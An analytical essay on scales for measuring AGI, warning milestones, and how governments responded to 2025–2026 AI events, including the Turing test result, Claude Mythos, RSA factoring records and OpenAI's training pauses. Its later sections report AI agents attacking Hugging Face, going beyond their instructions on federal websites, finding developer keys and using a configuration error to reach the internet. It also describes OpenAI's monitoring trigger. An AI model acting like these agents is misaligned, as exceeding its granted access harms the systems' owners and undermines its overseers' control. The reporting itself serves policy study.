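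A new total might also leave out some of the most striking progress since then. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would not raise the total. That is reasonable for a scale that ends at the level of a well-educated adult, but it makes the score a poor guide to abilities beyond that level.

The equal weights are the easiest part of the score to criticize. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would score 44 instead of 57 if storing memories counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, and 63 if storing memories did not count.

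Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Weak domains lower the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores' product, much more. By that measure Fourati gives GPT-5 16%, compared with 58% for the ordinary average in an early version of the data. Fourati prefers a third measure, which averages the results of a range of stricter and more lenient formulas and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

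The objection is sound, but the 16% is not very informative about GPT-5. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using one millionth of full marks gives 16%, while using 1% would give 39%, although no test could distinguish between two memories that weak. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a simpler remedy by reporting all ten scores. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

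The choice of domains is also open to dispute. Morris and colleagues had already cautioned that psychological tests designed for people might not measure the same thing in computers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that included Morris, gives a different list of ten, which includes attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. It does not treat speed, which is worth a tenth of Hendrycks's score, as a separate faculty, partly because speed depends on hardware.

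Burnell and colleagues also criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms in each faculty. This is a better basis for calling a system human-level than a grader's judgement, but in March 2026 good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition were still largely missing.

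### Where a contract would draw the line

If OpenAI and Microsoft had put one of these scales in their contract, they would still have had to choose a point on it. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter definition to the Exceptional level and most other definitions to the Competent level. On the same scale, OpenAI could have argued for Competent (the 50th percentile) and Microsoft for Exceptional (the 99th).

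A numerical score leaves similar choices about how to weight and combine its parts. Suppose a contract sets the threshold at 80 points, and a model has full marks in nine of ten domains but zero in the tenth, storing memories. The model meets the threshold with a score of 90 if the domains have equal weights. It falls short with 70 if memory counts for 30%, and with zero if the score is a strict geometric mean.

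The parties would also have to agree whether to test the model alone or with its tools and supporting software. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using a search tool to make up for unreliable recall as a workaround that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. The choice can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society.

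So with a scale, much of the dispute would be about where to draw the line, but the companies could settle it earlier. They could agree on the tasks, weights, tools and passing score when they signed, before either knew exactly whom the result would favour. They could then track the score as it rose and renegotiate before it reached the passing mark. They would need an outside tester, because OpenAI would gain from a high score and would know best how to get one.

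OpenAI and Microsoft now need to track only the date and the total paid to administer their revenue share, and no longer need to measure intelligence.

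## Public milestones that governments ignored or acted on

OpenAI and Microsoft made some terms of a contract depend on the arrival of AGI, then removed most of those terms. Governments have mostly avoided tying policy to milestones, although researchers have offered them lists of warning signs since at least 2020. AI systems have since shown some of those signs, and officials said little. In 2026, however, US officials acted on two discoveries by AI companies, one about hacking and one about encryption.

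### Canaries for AI

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article asking what would alert people that superintelligence was near. Coal miners once carried canaries because poisonous gas killed the birds before it harmed the miners. Etzioni proposed four equivalents for AI:

- a system that works out for itself what it needs to learn, then sets targets and gathers the data
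- a car that drives as well as a person
- a doctor that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

Etzioni did not count victories at games such as Go as "canaries", his term for early warnings of human-level AI, because human engineers had done most of the work. He also excluded the full Turing test, because a machine that passed it would show that human-level AI had already arrived. He thought that until a canary appeared, fear of superintelligence was a distraction from present problems. After that, he thought, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and agree on red lines.

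AI reached the conversation milestone, or "canary", first, no later than OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022. Governments responded to ChatGPT. In 2023, for example, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models to the draft AI Act. But legislators were reacting to a product with many millions of users rather than to the milestone itself, and the response did not produce off-switches. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

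In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic on the forum LessWrong had already objected to the timing. The critic agreed that an AI doctor as good as a human one would be a telling sign, but argued that human-level AI in general would be close by then and that preparing for it might take many years. The critic compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund pandemic planning until a local outbreak has begun to spread.

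In a comment on the same post, a reader pointed to a metric that was already improving. Etzioni had told Alexa that a trophy did not fit into a bag because "it" was too large, and Alexa could not help. On a standard collection of such puzzles, GPT-2 had recently raised the best score for language models from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. This closed more than a quarter of the gap, but anyone watching the canary at the time would have seen no warning.

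*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts first list the abilities that a larger development depends on. They then work together to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each ability to the others it helps make possible. An ability with many outgoing arrows makes a good canary, because its arrival could lead to several more. Suppose long-term memory has arrows to managing month-long projects, tutoring a pupil for a year and running a small business, while better speech has an arrow only to telephone sales. A government that can closely monitor only one ability should choose memory.

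The method depends on experts drawing the right arrows between abilities, and human experience can mislead them. An expert might have drawn an arrow from long-term memory to mathematics, since no person could master mathematics without it. Yet on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. A government that was waiting for memory to improve first would have had no warning of the progress in mathematics.

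### Conditions written afterwards

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 essay, lists conditions that someone in 2020 might have set for pausing AI development: deceptive behaviour, an escape from containment in a toy example, and some ability to act as an agent. By 2025 models had done or nearly done all of these things, and AI companies had not paused. The essay proposes that companies act as if they had made the commitment, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right protections and those are fully in place.

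The main weakness is hindsight, because someone writing in 2025 can pick conditions they know models have already met. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" is also so loose that a program that books restaurant tables might qualify. The author replies that it hardly matters whether models strictly met each condition, because developers should restrict a system when it looks potentially dangerous. That is a good reason to adopt a precaution that burdens developers little, but a weaker one for a halt that ends only when safety researchers agree with one another.

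Lists that people actually wrote in 2020 are a fairer test. By 2025, at least one of Etzioni's four "canaries", or warning milestones, had been met. But no one had a duty to act on it, so no company or government broke a promise by ignoring it.

### A language model passes the Turing test

In March 2025 Jones and Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that a machine had passed the test that Etzioni thought would come too late to be a warning. They used the three-party version that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research volunteers. They played 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages each.

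Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

| Machine | Chosen as the human by undergraduates' games | By Prolific games | Overall |
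|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Under the researchers' rule, a model passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which is easier with a small sample. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 Prolific games (42%), which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The same rate over 760 games would have been a clear failure. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes without the help of a small sample, because interrogators chose it over the real person in 185 of 254 games (73%).

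Passing the Turing test also depended on the judges, who made small talk in 61% of games. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions, but few did. The two-hour test in the Metaculus question on general AI is much harder to pass.

No government is known to have changed a policy because of the result. Third Way, an American think tank, published a memo on it seven months later, *AI Passed the Turing Test. What Does That Mean?* (Sexton, 2025), which proposes safety ratings for chatbots. By Etzioni's reasoning, the result meant that human-level AI had arrived, but hardly anyone drew that conclusion from a five-minute chat. According to an article in *Science*, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, although its focus on human-like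 intelligence still influences discussions of AGI.

An official who did take the result seriously would have had trouble deciding how to respond. Millions of people were already talking to chatbots, and the experiment did not identify a new victim or a fixable flaw.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

On 7 April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks at the Treasury to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, the model at which Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen steeply. Anthropic had held the model back from general release. It said Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

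Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, confirmed on Fox News that Bessent and Powell had gone over the cyber risks at the meeting to make sure the banks were aware of them (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). The meeting took fairly little effort to arrange, since many of the executives were already in Washington for another one (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

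Officials did not have to interpret a score or settle whether Mythos counted as AGI. Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with them, and banks were an obvious target. The flaws could also be found and repaired before attackers had a similar model. Notice & Comment's legal analysis *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes how Anthropic worked with the federal government to give a small group of vetted companies access to Mythos for defence.

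Whether Mythos also changed federal policy is harder to establish. In January 2025, President Donald Trump told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI. That July, the White House published a plan that treated AI as a race, mainly with China, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* recounts. Then, in June 2026, Trump signed an order that gave the government a chance to review powerful models before their release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a May draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the signed order allows only 30. A consultant quoted there attributes the delay in signing to objections from industry, including from the investor David Sacks.

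A connection between the order and Mythos is plausible, because the order came about two months later and also set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, but the timing and subject do not prove it. There is better evidence for why the White House weakened the review than for why it wanted one.

### The RSA record and the December discoveries

Encryption is one of the few fields with both a metric and a discovery to compare. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to get a very large number. Researchers test it by factoring published challenge numbers, whose size they give in bits.

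The record for factoring an RSA number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits using its Devin agent, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 using Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

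The record is useful because mathematicians know roughly how much harder each extra bit makes the job. For a number N, the work that the best published general method needs on an ordinary computer grows approximately as

work ≈ exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

| Size of the number | What it represents | Work compared with the 896-bit record |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Record from 2020 | One-seventh |
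| 862 bits | Record on 3 September 2026 | Two-fifths |
| 896 bits | Record on 19 September 2026 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | Older keys | About 30 times |
| 2,048 bits | Keys in common use | About 35 billion times |

Weis concluded that many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which is plausible because it requires only a thirtyfold increase in work. A 2,048-bit key remains far beyond the reach of this method. Progress is so predictable that the US standards agency, NIST, could act more than a decade ahead. Its guidance told federal agencies to stop creating digital signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013, so they had little new to do in response to the September records.

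A record also reflects how hard people have tried to break it. This one stayed flat for more than six years, then rose twice in 16 days because agents made the engineering easier. During the flat period, it understated what was possible by at least a factor of seven.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It says that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

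They had told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and linked the American advice to it. The discovery is therefore a documented cause of the advice, and officials acted on it before the milestone was public.

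Nobody could have predicted this discovery from the RSA record. The formula describes one method, so it shows how far off factoring a longer key is only as long as nobody finds a better method. The discovery might not change the record, since the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. A security planner can use the record to choose key lengths for the next decade, but also needs a replacement for RSA ready in case someone suddenly finds a better method.

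### What came before the September pause and the White House Accord

In the same week of September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and the White House announced a safety agreement with AI companies, but neither decision followed a public milestone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI halts some work after a cyberattack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face |
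| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses incidents on federal websites and, hours later, a new pause |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 23 October | OpenAI says it has resumed training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the first pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical threshold in the company's safety framework. As Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted on the second development without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra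 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). ABC News' headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), mentioned the incident but not the threshold.

The pause covered reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold afterwards. OpenAI also introduced a smaller trigger that works the same way. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that all this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

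The timing of OpenAI's September training pause is a misleading guide to its cause. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours later, and a reader could easily conclude that these incidents had caused it. But a later Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), said OpenAI paused after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September.

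When OpenAI resumed training four weeks later, it had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That remedy fits the later explanation, though the federal incidents may have added to the pressure.

The cause of the White House Accord is less clear. The one-page agreement asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents it as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the agreement includes protections against unintended access to computer systems. This supports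 Basu's reading. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

However, Trump had said only days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Condon reports that he considered fears of AI overblown. Other pressures had built up in the same weeks. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. Trump had also just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, although he then resisted calls for closer cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An agreement in which companies police themselves could have helped reassure the public, head off stricter laws, or both. The incidents probably helped bring about the agreement, but that is an inference from its timing and content.

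Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, stresses that the commitments are voluntary. They had no dates at first, but on 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

### Frozen lakes and AI charts

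Officials heard about Mythos and the encryption flaws from the companies, but the public usually has only charts and news of single events. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, climate change made a stronger impression on people who saw whether a lake froze each winter than on people who saw temperatures. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more (7.3 against 6.6 on a ten-point scale), although it had seen no temperatures.

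The effect remained when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph, so people had not simply missed the slope. Replacing "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F" weakened the effect when the trend was faint, but made little difference when the trend was clear. Emotional wording therefore explains only part of the effect.

Liu and colleagues give more weight to the illusion of sudden change. When a temperature is unusually high, an observer can attribute it to ordinary variation. A lake record shows only whether the lake froze each winter, so a run of winters without ice looks like a switch to a new climate. The researchers simulated an ideal statistical observer, and it made the same mistake.

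Their figures suggest that this illusion is not the whole story either. In the follow-up experiment, the average impact ratings were as follows.

| | Saw a sudden shift | Did not, or were unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature graph | 7.2 | 6.5 |
| Lake record | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The overall averages come to about 6.9 for the temperature group and 7.6 for the lake group. In the lake group, 73% perceived a shift, compared with 56% in the temperature group. If the lake group's share had also been 56% and the ratings in the table had stayed the same, its average would have been about 7.5. The larger share of people who saw a shift therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. The rest could come from how strongly people felt about the shift they saw, or from something about the lake. According to Grist, Liu had wondered whether a direct, visceral loss would make climate change more vivid.

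AI milestones differ from the freezing of a lake in two ways. A town loses its skating when its lake no longer freezes, while a proof of a famous conjecture takes nothing away from most people. A lake can also freeze one year and not the next, so its record contains many events. An AI ability rarely disappears once it has arrived, so a yes-or-no chart of one ability would contain a single change, and that change may be real.

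A closer equivalent would be a list of a hundred familiar jobs, marked each year to show which ones the best model could do. Researchers could show this list to one group and a time horizon graph with a matching trend to another. To learn anything about governance, they should also ask participants to divide a budget or choose between policies, because people can report more concern without committing to any action.

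Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares a chart with a milestone. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and includes a separate group who read articles about severe risks from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event. Their estimates of the risk rose by six percentage points on average, and by 12 points among those who already knew a little about the subject. But 54 of the 89 did not change their answer, and people who attend such an event are not typical of the public.

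### Focusing events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, offers a theory of when a sudden event changes policy. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly separately: problems that people want solved, policy ideas that specialists have developed, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely when the three briefly come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or crisis can open the window by drawing attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought it usually had to reinforce an existing worry or be followed by similar events.

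Thomas Birkland gave a stricter definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a definable place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it was able to pass the Oil Pollution Act the year after the spill because it had years of draft bills to work from.

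The Turing test result meets few of these conditions. It was public and seemed sudden, but no particular group stood to be harmed by it. The Hugging Face attack fits much better because it had a victim and was widely known. More incidents followed, providing the repetition that Kingdon thought such events usually needed.

Mythos and the encryption flaws fit Birkland's definition poorly in one respect, because officials learned about them before the public did. This may have helped, since the National Security Agency could advise sensitive networks before attackers knew there was anything to look for. But this relies on companies choosing to tell the government, and the public cannot press officials to act on a danger it has not heard of.

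### Harm or a remedy?

It is tempting to conclude that governments act only after someone gets hurt. The cases of 2025 and 2026 do not support this.

| Event | Known harm beforehand | Remedy available | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test passed | None from the test | None agreed | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None known from the model | Finding and repairing flaws | Warning to banks |
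| RSA record reaches 896 bits | None known | Longer keys, already standard | Little needed |
| OpenAI's agents on outside systems | Unauthorised access | Tighter controls and audits | Voluntary accord, cause uncertain |
| Flaws in current cryptography | None known | Newer standards | Advice to switch faster |

The two responses with the clearest causes came before any known harm, and in both cases officials could recommend something specific. A simple calculation shows why this matters. A measure is worth taking if

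chance of the harm × size of the harm × share that the measure prevents > cost of the measure

A 10% chance of a $50 billion loss is an expected loss of $5 billion. A measure that costs $1 billion and prevents half of the harm is worth $2.5 billion, so an official should take it. If it prevents only 5%, it is worth $250 million, which is less than it costs. If there is no remedy, the expected benefit of acting is zero however alarming the news is, and the official can do little except fund research.

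Actual harm still helps when a remedy is expensive or an industry objects to it, because it makes the probability of harm hard to dispute. OpenAI lost weeks of training during its August pause, and gave an actual attack as one reason for pausing. Updating encryption ahead of an attack also costs money, but few people have a strong interest in opposing it.

Five events are too few to separate these explanations, and the events with a remedy also had other features that made a response more likely. The Treasury deals with banks, and the National Security Agency is responsible for protecting sensitive networks, so each warning reached an office whose job was to respond. No office has that job when a chatbot passes for a person. The companies also gave officials technical evidence in private, which may have convinced them more than a public announcement would have.

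If remedies do matter most, officials may focus on the dangers that are easiest to fix and neglect a worse one that nobody knows how to address. A government can reduce that risk by paying for remedies before it needs them. In 2016, NIST began looking for encryption that would resist quantum computers, and it published its first finished standards in August 2024. When AI models found flaws in older methods in 2026, the replacement had been ready for more than two years, even though the project had not been designed for that threat.
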